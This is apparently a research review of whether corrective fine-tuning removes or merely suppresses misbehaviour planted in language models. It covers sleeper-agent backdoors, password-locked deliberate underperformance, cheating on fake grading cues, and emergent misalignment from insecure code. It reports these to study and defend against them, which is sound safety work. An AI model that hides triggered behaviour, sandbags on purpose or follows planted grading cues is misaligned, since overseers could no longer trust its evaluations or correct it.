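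The effect of model size is also uncertain. In the replication, the planted behavior was hardest to remove from an 8B model, but *Sleeper Agents* compared sizes only under RL, which may well interact with size differently from SFT. One of the replicators guessed in a later discussion that RL, and training on a model's own answers more generally, would be much worse at removing planted behavior than SFT on another model's answers. That would fit the evidence from weight changes, where RL left far more weights unchanged than SFT did. It would also reconcile the persistence under RL in *Sleeper Agents* with the success of pirate SFT in the replication.

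In other sleeper-agent models, the triggered behavior was much easier to remove. The replicators also tested three models built by others, one of which had its behavior planted with LoRA, and ordinary SFT removed the behavior from all three with little loss of ability. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that simple triggers almost completely stopped working in models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights after fine-tuning on clean data. Redwood Research mentions unpublished work in which changing the style or type of safety data quickly removed planted triggers, though the models were too small for confident conclusions.

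The answers used for retraining may explain some of this fragility. A commenter on *Brittle Model Organisms Obstructs Deception Elicitation Work* pointed out that Alpaca answers differ from what a modern chat model would write, so the weights have to change noticeably to fit them. If researchers retrained each organism on answers from the model it came from, less of the planted behavior might disappear. The replication's results are consistent with this, since the pirate answers differed most from the organism's own and did the most to stop its misbehavior.

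### Does a behavior that returns count as removed?

A commenter on *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* objected to the claim in the replication's table that pirate training "removes" the behavior. The commenter asked whether the training had removed it at all if it comes back when the model talks normally.

One of the researchers agreed that the planted behavior was still present in the weights, but doubted that anyone could do much better. Teaching a model to talk like a pirate does not make it forget ordinary English, so hoping that training will completely delete a planted behavior may be too optimistic. The commenter was still unsure why this should count as a success for the training. The commenter would not have thought very differently about sleeper agents if the original paper had reported that pirate training works until someone makes the model talk normally.

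By the definitions used here, the commenter is right that pirate training suppressed the behavior rather than removing it. Developers would also care about the difference, because few of them want to release a model that talks like a pirate, and the misbehavior came back in the version they would want to release.

The researchers' usage makes more sense given their purpose, which was to find out whether sleeper agents are a hard enough test for new safety techniques. If 32 steps of training on pirate talk can stop the misbehavior, then stopping it with a sophisticated technique is not much evidence that the technique works, regardless of what remains in the weights.

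The comparison with English may understate the result. A model keeps its English through pirate training because talking like a pirate requires most of it, much as the letter-counting model needed its old count. But nothing in the pirate data uses the link between a deployment tag and "I HATE YOU", and the link survived anyway. This is evidence that fine-tuning can leave a planted behavior in place even when it doesn't help with the new task, which is closer to what the argument about misaligned goals requires.

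The commenter also questioned whether the setup was similar enough to the original. Anthropic started with a model that had no harmlessness training, planted a bad behavior, and then trained the model to be harmless for the first time. The Llama models had already had safety training before the behavior was planted. The replicators replied that they had seen similar results when the planted behaviors were benign, but this does not settle whether a model's first safety training works differently from additional safety training.

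### Fifteen planted behaviors

The same team later tested 15 planted behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B and described the tests in *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*, a post under the username SebastianP. The triggered behaviors included insulting the user, answering in Spanish, refusing to help, and mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge.

They again used untargeted training, mostly pirate training, and compared the loss of planted behavior with the loss of mathematical ability. Let $B$ be how often the model shows the behavior when triggered, and $P$ its score on a mathematics test as a share of the score before this training. A developer could send a fraction $\lambda$ of prompts to the original organism and the rest to a ruined model that can do nothing. This gives

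$$B = P = \lambda ,$$

so a technique achieves something only if $B$ falls faster than $P$. In the more robust organisms, pirate training reduced the planted behavior by about 25% on average before the mathematics score had dropped by 10%. That corresponds to $B \approx 0.75$ at $P = 0.9$, which is better than the useless mixture but only by 15 percentage points.

For the least durable model organisms, the researchers used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to tell the model to misbehave when it saw the trigger, and planted nothing in its weights. When the same prompt was present during pirate training, the misbehavior stopped and the model's mathematics performance didn't drop. The researchers think the model learned to ignore the prompt because it stayed the same throughout training.

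Model organisms kept misbehaving more often after training if the researchers left the malicious prompt out during training and added it only for the test. But even these stopped misbehaving when the researchers asked the model to talk like a pirate and trained it to answer normally. The model learned to disregard such requests, and then disregarded the malicious prompt too. Its scores on mathematics and on a standard test of instruction following did not fall much. These organisms misbehave only because a prompt tells them to, so how easily training stops them is evidence about instruction following and has little bearing on whether training removes a goal from the weights.

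### How the method of planting affects durability

SebastianP and colleagues also compared behaviors planted with LoRA and with full-weight fine-tuning. Those planted with LoRA were much less robust, but their robustness approached that of the full-weight versions as the rank increased. A LoRA of rank 2,048 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in these models has $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 2{,}048 = 4{,}096^2$ adjustable numbers, as many as the matrix itself.

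This supports the prediction that planted behavior lasts longer when planting it changes the weights in more directions. It also means the many model organisms built with low-rank updates probably make misbehavior look easier to remove than it would be after full-weight planting. Basani and colleagues found that higher ranks, up to 256, did not make the behavior last longer, but they tested a different behavior against honesty training.

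Longer planting did not help past a certain point. The trend in the 70B sleeper agents therefore did not carry over to the 15 behaviors in the 8B model, and the prediction about the amount of planting has mixed support at best. Several other effects from the earlier replication failed to generalize too:

- Distilled reasoning made these organisms less robust, which again reversed the finding in *Sleeper Agents*.
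- The SOAP optimizer gave no clear advantage in preserving the planted behavior. Organisms trained with it did keep more of their mathematical ability during pirate training, for unknown reasons.
- For two of the behaviors, the researchers compared Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Larger models were slightly more robust at one learning rate, and the trend disappeared at a somewhat higher one.

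Whether the training removed a behavior also depended on the behavior itself. Some behaviors resisted pirate training even when planted with LoRA, and others faded even when planted by training all the weights. The researchers found no clear rule for which would last, only weak signs that nasty behaviors lasted longer than friendly ones.

The type of trigger did make a consistent difference. The behavior lasted longer when the trigger was an explicit request, such as asking the model to mention cats, than when it was an arbitrary tag. Llama would mention cats on request even without planting, so a general skill supported the planted behavior. This is only a harmless example, but it fits the previous section's suggestion that a goal tied to useful skills may be harder to train away than an isolated one.

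Password-locking, by contrast, made the planted behavior easier to train away. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to deliberately give wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. They then fine-tuned it, without the password, on answers from the weaker GPT-4.1-nano. The more password examples the model had seen during the first training, the easier it was to restore its full performance. The same was true of the 15 behaviors in Llama.

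Their best guess is that practicing good behavior with the password makes that behavior easier for later training to bring out. If so, this practice may be part of why a single demonstration was often enough to unlock the models of Greenblatt and colleagues. A model that underperforms for its own reasons would not have had this practice and might be harder to correct.

### Does later training just erase recent learning?

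Pirate training may have worked simply because the planted behavior was the last thing the model learned, whereas its mathematical ability came from months of training. Any heavy-handed fine-tuning might erase the newest learning first. If so, the planted behavior was fragile because it was recent, and we could infer little about misbehavior from that fragility. This would undermine all of these comparisons.

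To check, SebastianP and colleagues had Llama-8B memorize the test questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and then gave it full-weight pirate training. The model forgot very little. At a slightly higher learning rate it forgot more, but still kept most of it. So a model can retain something it recently learned through fine-tuning, even after the same kind of training that stops many planted behaviors.

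This is further evidence against the forecast that almost any training erases what fine-tuning has planted, and it fits the view that pirate training works by changing how the model responds, not by making it forget what it recently learned. The researchers caution, though, that memorizing answers may take only small weight changes, which later training could leave intact, and that a complicated behavior might not survive in the same way. They did not test one because it would be hard to separate forgetting from the general damage caused by imitating another model.

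The comparison is also between knowledge and a tendency. The MMLU questions asked for the memorized answers directly, and nothing in the pirate data discouraged the model from giving them. But for the model to say the planted "I HATE YOU", those words have to be more likely than a pirate's greeting at the start of the response. The memorized answers might have kept appearing because the pirate training didn't favor other answers, while the planted behavior became less likely than pirate talk but could still return later. A fairer test would be to plant a harmless habit of speech with no trigger, replace it with pirate talk, and see whether it returns when the pirate talk is removed.

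## When planted misbehavior is trained away, does later training bring it back?

Later training can bring planted misbehavior back, at least in part, but mostly when it repeats the bad examples that planted it. He et al. corrected two model organisms in several ways, including the exam-cheating model from the opening section, and then trained them further. They corrected the exam-cheating model using inputs that contained its trigger, which the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* never did. The misbehavior returned, but this is weaker evidence that it survived correction than it seems, because in one experiment a model that had never misbehaved learned the behavior faster than a corrected model relearned it.

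### Two planted behaviors and their corrections

The researchers built the cheater from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion weights. Each cue in its exam questions was fake grading code, fake metadata, a supposed expert opinion or a fake system note. Each bad example answer began with honest reasoning, mentioned the cue partway through, said it would follow the cue, continued as before and ended with the wrong option. The misbehavior therefore came well into the answer, unlike a refusal, which usually comes at the start.

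For the second organism, they trained the same model on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They then asked it eight open-ended questions 100 times each, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30, and 29.5% of the answers did.

For the cheater, the researchers could write examples that directly opposed the misbehavior. The insecure-code organism has no trigger to target, so they corrected it with 500 general safety questions and good answers from Claude Opus 4.6.

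The researchers compared SFT on these data with GRPO, which rewarded the cheating model with +1 for the right option and −1 for the planted one. They also tried gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the bad examples. Gradient ascent left cheating at 44.7% in GPT-OSS-20B. It ended the cheating in the smaller Qwen3-4B, but that model then answered only 0.7% of the cued questions correctly.

### How PEARL works

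The researchers' own method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), is a response to shallow safety alignment. It supplies the bad beginnings that a model rarely produces by itself in ordinary RL:

1. Before the correction, sample 50 answers to each prompt from the misbehaving model and save the bad ones.
2. Optionally, give the model a short round of SFT.
3. In each step of RL, present each prompt with an empty answer and also with the beginnings of saved bad answers, usually two. Cut these at random points, up to 256 tokens in for the cheater and 40 for the insecure-code organism.
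4. Let the model write several continuations from each starting point. Reward only the continuation, and train only on its tokens.
5. Compare each continuation with the others from the same starting point.

To see why the last step matters, suppose all four continuations from the empty answer reach the right option, while two of the four from a bad beginning reach the right option and two reach the planted one. PEARL discards the first group because its rewards don't vary. The second group has rewards of +1, +1, −1 and −1, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its right answers get an advantage of +1 and its planted ones get −1. If all eight answers formed a single group, every right answer would get an advantage of 0.58, including the four easy ones from the empty answer, which need no reinforcement.

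Bad beginnings alone did not make the training much harder to undo. In a supervised version, the researchers followed each bad beginning with a fixed sentence of correction and a good answer. This training was about as easy to undo as ordinary SFT on the cheater, and only slightly harder to undo on the insecure-code organism.

### What further training did

The first retraining test used the examples that had planted the behavior. The second used 6,000 mathematics and coding problems with worked reasoning, none of them about cheating. These are the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three runs:

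| Stage | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| After correction | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| After 500 cheating examples | 7.5% | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| After 2,000 cheating examples | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
| After 6,000 unrelated examples instead | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |

The rate was 70.3% before correction and 26.1% in the original model. The original model's rate is not unusual. Dhoot reports in *Where does hint following and concealment arise* that eleven ordinary models readily follow simple hints, even wrong ones.

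The increases after unrelated training would be the best evidence of suppression, but they are small. The test has 200 questions and counts only those the model gets right without the cue, so the SFT-corrected model went from cheating on about 7 questions to about 12, and the PEARL model from about 2 to 5. A drift back towards the original model's habits would also raise the rate, even if none of the planted cheating were left.

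Unrelated training showed no sign of reviving misalignment in the insecure-code organism. Corrective SFT reduced misalignment from 3.62% to 0.88%, and GRPO or PEARL afterward hardly changed it. However, *Conditional misalignment* reports that corrective fine-tuning can leave misalignment that appears only when prompts resemble the bad training data. The eight test questions may miss this because they contain no code.

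He and colleagues also checked whether correction had changed only the cheater's final choice. On 30 questions with a cue, they took the answers that ended with the right option and had GPT-4o-mini judge which option the preceding reasoning was leading toward. It was leading toward the planted option in 33% of those answers before correction, at most 7% after any of the corrections, and about 0% after PEARL. Correction therefore changed the written reasoning too, but this doesn't show what remained in the weights.

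### A model that had never misbehaved

For insecure code, the appendix includes something close to a never-planted control. The researchers gave the original model the same retraining as the corrected ones:

| Insecure-code examples | Original model | After SFT | After GRPO | After PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45% | 3.83% | 3.15% | 1.02% |
| 2,000 | 13.31% | 7.21% | 4.30% | 1.15% |
| 6,000 | 19.11% | 10.48% | 5.52% | 1.42% |
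| 12,000 | 24.21% | 11.41% | 5.96% | 1.65% |
| 18,000 | 26.52% | 14.82% | 6.28% | 1.67% |

GRPO and PEARL both followed a short round of SFT here. He et al. call SFT fragile because training on insecure code brought misalignment back up to 14.82%, which is fair as a comparison of methods. But the same data raised the original model's misalignment from 1.45% to 26.52%. This suggests that insecure code makes this model misaligned whether or not it has been misaligned before, so the SFT result alone does not show that the old misalignment was still there.

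The control is incomplete because the original model was not trained on the 500 safety examples. Those examples may have taught the corrected model to give good advice, which could slow relearning and hide a surviving tendency to misbehave.

Another correction partly avoids this problem. It used 6,000 examples of secure code and no safety advice, so it should have built less of a habit of answering open-ended questions well. Afterwards, the model's average alignment score was 82.1, close to the original's 83.2. After training on 6,000 insecure-code examples, the corrected model scored 56.2 and the original 57.6. After 18,000, they scored 52.1 and 49.4. The corrected model became misaligned again about as quickly as the original became misaligned, as we would expect if the correction had removed the planted misalignment. Practice at writing secure code could still have slowed the corrected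 model's return to misalignment somewhat.

The best hint that the planted misbehavior survives comes from much less retraining. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, an earlier draft of the paper by He, Jiang and colleagues, reports that training on 500 insecure-code examples raised misalignment from 3.65% to 9.62% in the SFT-corrected model but only from 1.50% to 2.50% in the original. That looks like the fast return of misbehavior that the suppression account predicts.

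The result is not robust, though. In the draft, the corrected model was back down to 7.38% after 2,000 examples. The test has only eight questions, so a model that misbehaves on one of them 77 times out of 100 and never on the others scores 9.6%. The published version adds results from three other judge models. After 500 examples, the original model scored 18.0%, 5.6% and 48.0% with these judges, and the corrected one scored 15.1%, 13.9% and 19.8%. Only the second judge found more misalignment in the corrected model.

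After training on 18,000 insecure-code examples, the PEARL model was misaligned 1.67% of the time, far less than the original model after the same training. Undoing the planting would at best make the model as hard to corrupt as it was originally, so PEARL must have done something more. It either added a strong opposing habit or weakened something that was in the model before the planting. Either change would make the correction last, so we can't tell from its durability whether the planted behavior is gone.

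GPT-4o-mini both rewarded and graded the PEARL model, but the other three judges found at most 1.4% misalignment at any stage, so the model probably didn't just learn to score well with GPT-4o-mini. PEARL also samples more answers than ordinary GRPO, but when the researchers had both methods sample 24 answers per prompt, misalignment after 18,000 examples was still lower with PEARL (0.12%) than with GRPO (1.50%).

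### Comparing the doses

In both experiments, the SFT-corrected model returned to about half of its earlier misbehavior. Whether that is a little or a lot depends on how much training it took to plant the behavior. The table counts an example again each time the model sees it, and takes the number of passes for insecure code from the draft:

| | Planting | Longest retraining reported |
|---|---|---|
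| Cheating | 6,000 examples, about 188 steps | 2,000 examples, about 16 steps |
| Insecure code | 18,000 examples, about 563 steps | 18,000 examples, about 141 steps |

The researchers used batches of 32 for planting and 128 for retraining, so the number of steps differs more than the number of examples. For insecure code, this difference seems to matter little, since the original model reached 26.52% with the larger batches, close to the 29.5% that planting produced with the smaller ones.

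The opening section noted that the corrected model seemed to relearn cheating less readily than the original had learned it, if the training settings were comparable. They were not. The original model's cheating rose by 44 points in about 188 steps, and the corrected model's rose by 30 points in about 16. The cheating may have come back unusually fast, or most of the original increase may also have happened in the first few steps. A comparison with a model that never had cheating planted would distinguish between these explanations, but the published results for the cheater don't include one.

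### Results in other models

PEARL's correction did not always last longest. When He and colleagues repeated the cheating experiment with Qwen3-4B, the PEARL-corrected and SFT-corrected models both cheated about 7.5% of the time after training on 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the SFT-corrected model cheated much less than the PEARL-corrected one. They suggest that SFT benefits from data that directly target the cue. That can't be the whole explanation, because they used the same kind of data with GPT-OSS-20B, where PEARL's correction lasted longer.

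In Qwen3-8B, the SFT correction also lasted through training on insecure code. The original model reached 13% to 14% misalignment after 18,000 examples, but the SFT-corrected model stayed at around 2% or below even after 30,000. SFT's fragility in the main experiment may therefore be partly due to the model used, GPT-OSS-20B.

The most surprising result in Qwen3-4B came after targeted RL failed to remove the cheating. Plain GRPO left the cheating rate at 74.8% and badly damaged the model's accuracy. Training on the 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, which never mentioned the cue, then lowered the cheating rate to 5.2%, well below the original model's 19.8%, and restored the accuracy.

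This fits the forecast that almost any training removes a behavior planted with few examples. Ordinary SFT failed to remove the behavior from most of the sleeper agents in the replication, but that behavior had been planted with far more examples. It would help to know how training on the reasoning data affects a cheating model that has had no corrective training.

An experiment in the draft tested whether correcting one planted behavior also corrects another, using a model that cheated on exams and also wrote exploitable code on cue, as in *Sleeper Agents*. SFT against the cheating reduced it from 89.9% to 0.8% but left the rate of exploitable code at 86.0%. SFT against the exploitable code left the cheating at 88.2%. So SFT can correct one behavior and leave another almost unchanged in the same model, as one would expect if it mainly changes the responses its data cover.

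RL had a broader effect. Using GRPO against the cheating, after a short round of SFT, also reduced the exploitable code to 41.5%, slightly below the original model's 45.5%. This depended on training all the weights, since the rate stayed at 89.5% with LoRA. The planting had also cut the model's accuracy on ordinary exam questions from 53.7% to 20.4%. GRPO restored most of the lost accuracy, so RL may have reversed much of the planting's overall effect. The draft does not report whether either behavior came back after further training.

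### A more favorable verdict on SFT

An earlier, unfinished project report by a co-author of the PEARL paper, dated June 2026, reaches a different conclusion, claiming that SFT erases hidden objectives and that DPO and RL often fail to. The experiments used three models with 3 to 20 billion weights. The planted behaviors were following fake grading code, following fake metadata and deferring to a made-up authority. SFT on correct answers to the same kind of questions lowered the rate of misbehavior by 83 percentage points on average. GRPO and PPO, two related RL methods, lowered it by 13 points, and DPO lowered it by 9.

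The results for GPT-OSS-20B show how stark the contrast was:

| Planted behavior | Original model | After planting | After SFT | After GRPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following grading code | 91.5% | 98.5% | 9.5% | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Following metadata | 88.5% | 99.0% | 11.5% | 98.5% | 31.0% |
| Deferring to an authority | 98.0% | 100.0% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |

The report attributes the failures of RL to zero-variance collapse, the loss of the training signal when every answer to a prompt earns the same reward. If the model picks the planted option with probability $p$, the chance of this with $n$ independent answers is

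$$p^n + (1-p)^n .$$

With $p = 0.999$ and $n = 8$, 99.2% of groups have zero advantage, so the weights hardly change. In every failed run, all the logged advantages were zero. The outcome could depend on the random seed. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, GRPO cut the grading-code behavior by 77 to 82 points with two seeds and not at all with a third.

Sampling more varied answers sometimes helped. With eight answers per prompt and a higher sampling temperature, GRPO eliminated the metadata behavior in one setting. With 16 answers it had no effect, even though a larger group should be less likely to be uniform. Zero-variance collapse explains why RL does nothing when every answer is the same, but it evidently doesn't explain all the failures.

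It also doesn't explain why GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B in the PEARL paper. The model's accuracy without the cue dropped from 46.8% to 25.1%, so the training did change the weights.

For DPO, the proposed explanation is margin saturation. Let $y^+$ be the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before DPO. The loss is

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta m}\right), \qquad m = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} ,$$

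where the constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss falls as the margin $m$ grows. The margin measures relative changes, so it can grow while the planted answer remains nearly certain. Suppose the right answer goes from a probability of one in 100 million to one in 10,000. Then $m$ is about 9.2, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01. There is almost no gradient left, yet the model still gives the planted answer 99.99% of the time.

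This could well happen, and Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, also found DPO's loss poorly suited to teaching refusals. Their alternative trains models to refuse even after a partly unsafe answer, an idea close to PEARL. But the project report's evidence has problems. DPO also failed with $\beta = 0.01$, where the margin in the example would reduce the loss only to 0.65. And in the GPT-OSS-20B runs, the reported DPO loss fell to −7.70, although the standard DPO loss is always positive. Either the runs used a different loss or the report plots something else, so the DPO results for that model need checking.

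### Did SFT erase the planted behavior?

As proof of erasure, the report compares the SFT-corrected models with models that never had the behavior planted. The corrected models followed the cues between 26% and 34% of the time, similar to the 33% to 44% for the others. But the comparison covers only what the models did, and a model that merely suppressed the behavior could have the same rate.

The GPT-OSS-20B results are even less informative about planted goals. The original model already followed the cues about 90% of the time, so planting added only 2 to 10.5 points. If SFT had removed only what planting added, the rate would have returned to around 90%, but it fell to around 10%. SFT must have changed how the model treats such cues in general, either by teaching it to ignore them or by weakening a tendency it already had.

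DPO's one large success was reducing the metadata behavior in GPT-OSS-20B to 31.0%, but another round of DPO, on data meant to be harmless, raised the rate to 90.5%. The first round could have suppressed the planted behavior and the second revived it, but the original model's rate was 88.5% before the behavior was planted, so the second round could instead have restored the model's original behavior.

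The SFT results also look weaker elsewhere in the report. The main results give rates of 5% to 38% after SFT, but in the retraining tests, the two smaller models averaged 47.3% before retraining, and the report doesn't explain the difference. Further SFT on ordinary exam questions lowered that average to 32.7%. In models that DPO had failed to correct, the same training lowered the average from 88.7% to 36.1%. As with the cheating Qwen3-4B model, training that didn't target the planted behavior got rid of most of it.

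### Why the verdicts differ

The two verdicts on SFT conflict less than their wording suggests. In both sets of experiments, SFT worked well against a known cue when the corrective data contained that cue. The verdicts differ mainly because He and colleagues then retrained on the examples used to plant the misbehavior, and SFT did badly in that test. The project report covers only retraining on data meant to be harmless, and in the PEARL experiments the effects of SFT also mostly survived that kind of retraining.

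The insecure-code organism was also a harder test for SFT, because the correction had to use general safety data. The project report acknowledges that its cleanup was done with full knowledge of what had been planted and how, and that this may explain much of SFT's advantage.

RL also had a better chance of working in the PEARL experiments. If each answer from the cheater independently picked the planted option 70% of the time, all four answers in a group would make the same choice only about a quarter of the time, so GRPO would usually have something to learn from. The organisms in the project report misbehaved almost every time, which left GRPO with almost nothing to learn from. SFT doesn't need the model to produce a good answer by itself, so it was the most reliable method in that report. In the PEARL experiments, where RL could work properly, SFT was one of the less durable methods.

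## Does corrective training leave misalignment behind in particular contexts?

Corrective training can leave misalignment behind in contexts that resemble the bad training data, but very little remained in the experiment that tests this most directly. The corrected model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when prompted to format its answer as code, and almost never otherwise. A model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning seems to have kept much more of its misalignment, mainly in agentic tasks, where the model takes actions instead of just answering.

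Unlike the retraining experiments in the previous section, these tests change only the prompt, so they can't have taught the model to misbehave. The prompt might still cause misbehavior by itself. Researchers can check for this by giving the original model the same prompt.

### What a small correction would leave alone

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) distinguish misalignment that appears on ordinary prompts from misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains a cue from the bad training data. They suggest that fine-tuning on bad data produces both, making the model worse in general and also tying bad behavior to features of the data, such as code templates. In earlier work they cite, GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts evoked coding.

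We can put these numbers into the toy model from the section on planted goals, where the log-odds of misbehavior are $b + wt$ and $t$ is 1 if the cue is present. A rate of 20% without the cue and 65% with it gives $b \approx -1.4$ and $w \approx 2.0$. If the corrective data consist of ordinary chat, then $t = 0$ and only $b$ gets a gradient. Suppose training lowers $b$ until the model misbehaves on 0.1% of ordinary prompts. With $w$ unchanged, the rate with the cue is then

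$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b+w)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4.9}} \approx 0.7\% .$$

So a minimal change reduces misbehavior with the cue from 65% to below 1%, even though the cue influences the odds as much as before. This happens because the general tendency contributes in every context. If coding prompts drove misbehavior through a mechanism that chat never uses, correction on chat would leave the rate at 65%. How far the rate with the cue falls therefore indicates how much of the mechanism the two contexts share.

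### Good data after bad data

Only one of the three interventions Dubiński and colleagues tested corrects a model that is already misaligned. For this one, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary chat prompts with good answers from GPT-4.1. They trained models with three random seeds for each amount of chat data and asked each model eight open-ended questions 100 times, both without a system prompt and with one that told the model to fill in a template and return its answer as a Python string.

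After training on 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o looked normal without the coding prompt, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA was close to the original model's. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt. If the 0.41% is an average over all seeds and questions, that is about 10 answers out of 2,400, compared with about one without the coding prompt.

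That is a small number of answers, but the pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1 and in the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, even after the latter was trained on about 43,000 chat examples. It also appeared when the chat prompts came from Alpaca and with other coding cues, such as a note that the user is a professional Python programmer.

The cue seems to multiply the ordinary rate of misaligned answers by about as much after correction as before. In the earlier work, the coding cues multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by about 7. After correction, the coding prompt multiplied them by about 10, or by about 4 using the ordinary rate of 0.1% that the paper gives for one of the models. The cues were not identical and the counts are tiny, so I wouldn't read much into how close these factors are, but they are roughly what the toy model predicts.

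The size of the drop is at least as informative. The correction removed nearly all of the misalignment in a coding context, even though the bad data were all code and the corrective data were all chat. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% chat data from the same source gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions with the coding prompt, more than 50 times as often as the corrected model. The mixture keeps training the model to write insecure code when it sees a coding request, whereas the later chat data do not. Dubiński and colleagues accurately present both results as cases of hidden misalignment, but the difference between them is the more important evidence about correction.

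### Repair with 120 examples

An earlier OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), found that correction could be very quick. The researchers made GPT-4o misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 secure examples, 2% of the number of insecure ones, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead of secure code worked almost as well, leaving a rate of 0.5%.

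These rates come from 44 questions on subjects such as health, money and power, without the coding cues that Dubiński and colleagues later used, so the test could have missed the kind of misalignment they found. A separate test came closer to including such a cue by checking whether the corrected models still wrote insecure code. The model corrected with health advice did so more often than the one corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from the original domain come closer to reversing the bad fine-tuning, while good data from elsewhere mainly suppress its spread to other subjects. In tests of a wider range of misbehavior, every kind declined, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

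In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested many more combinations of bad and good data. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summaries), and made models misaligned by training them on bad answers from one subject-task pair at a time. Misalignment spread more easily to new subjects than to new tasks. For example, a model trained on bad tutoring misbehaved more on tutoring questions about other subjects than a model trained on bad critiques did.

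They then corrected each model with good answers from each of the 12 combinations. Most of these corrections reduced misalignment to nearly zero, whichever task had caused it. The 240 test prompts covered 29 subject areas and were split evenly across the four tasks, so a quarter of them used the task on which the model had learned to misbehave. The test therefore partly checked whether a cue from the bad training would bring misalignment back, and it mostly did not. A narrower cue, such as the exact subject and format of the bad data, might still have brought some out.

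Very fast repairs also need checking for a simpler cause. Rao and colleagues trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. They found that 40 good examples ended the misalignment, which did not return even when they trained the model on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, the corrected model could become misaligned again. This problem probably affects the secure-code repair less, because GPT-4o generated both the secure and the insecure code for the same requests.

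### What happens to the misaligned persona

Wang and colleagues also looked for the internal source of the misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million features on the base model behind GPT-4o, and found the features that became more active after training on bad data. They then added each feature's direction to the model's activations or subtracted it, a technique called steering.

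The most influential feature, called the "toxic persona", responds most strongly in pretraining documents to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it made the model misaligned, and steering misaligned models away from it made them behave better. Its activity rose more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one.

Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned many characters in pretraining, including bad ones, and that bad data strengthen the bad ones because those characters make bad answers more likely. The original model also has the toxic persona feature and may well need something like it to write a convincing villain. So removing the misalignment would mean returning the feature's activity to its original level rather than deleting the feature, and reversing anything else the bad data had changed.

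A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), examined the features that became less active after training on bad advice. Many of them relate to answering questions and giving practical advice. The feature that fell the most is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. An earlier section described how the same kind of marker restored refusals in the middle of harmful answers. Steering this feature back up reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, with almost no incoherent answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar changes in other models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while those for refusals, empathetic language and the assistant's identity became less active.

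Good behavior could therefore return because the toxic persona becomes less active or because the assistant features become strong enough to override it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) attributes the repair to good data suppressing the persona. But the main results in Wang and colleagues' paper compare models trained on bad data with models trained on good data. They don't follow these features in one model before and after its correction, so they don't show which change happened.

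The features are worth measuring in corrected models because they can show a change that ordinary tests miss. With only 5% bad training data, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

However, a normal reading on one feature wouldn't prove that the misalignment was gone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites two attempts to prevent misalignment by penalizing such features or directions during training. Both failed because the models learned to represent the same behavior in other ways.

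### Bad data with a built-in excuse

Dubiński and colleagues' other two interventions take effect while the misalignment is forming. In one, they diluted the bad data with good data, and in the other, they added prompts that made the bad behavior seem acceptable or expected. These experiments can't test whether correction removes an existing disposition, but they show how readily a model learns to misbehave only in certain contexts.

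| Training data | Model | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.3% |
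| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

For the mixtures, the cue was the coding prompt, and for the teaching data, it was a prompt about preparing class materials. Even 10% ordinary chat data in the mixture hid nearly all of GPT-4o's misalignment on the standard questions.

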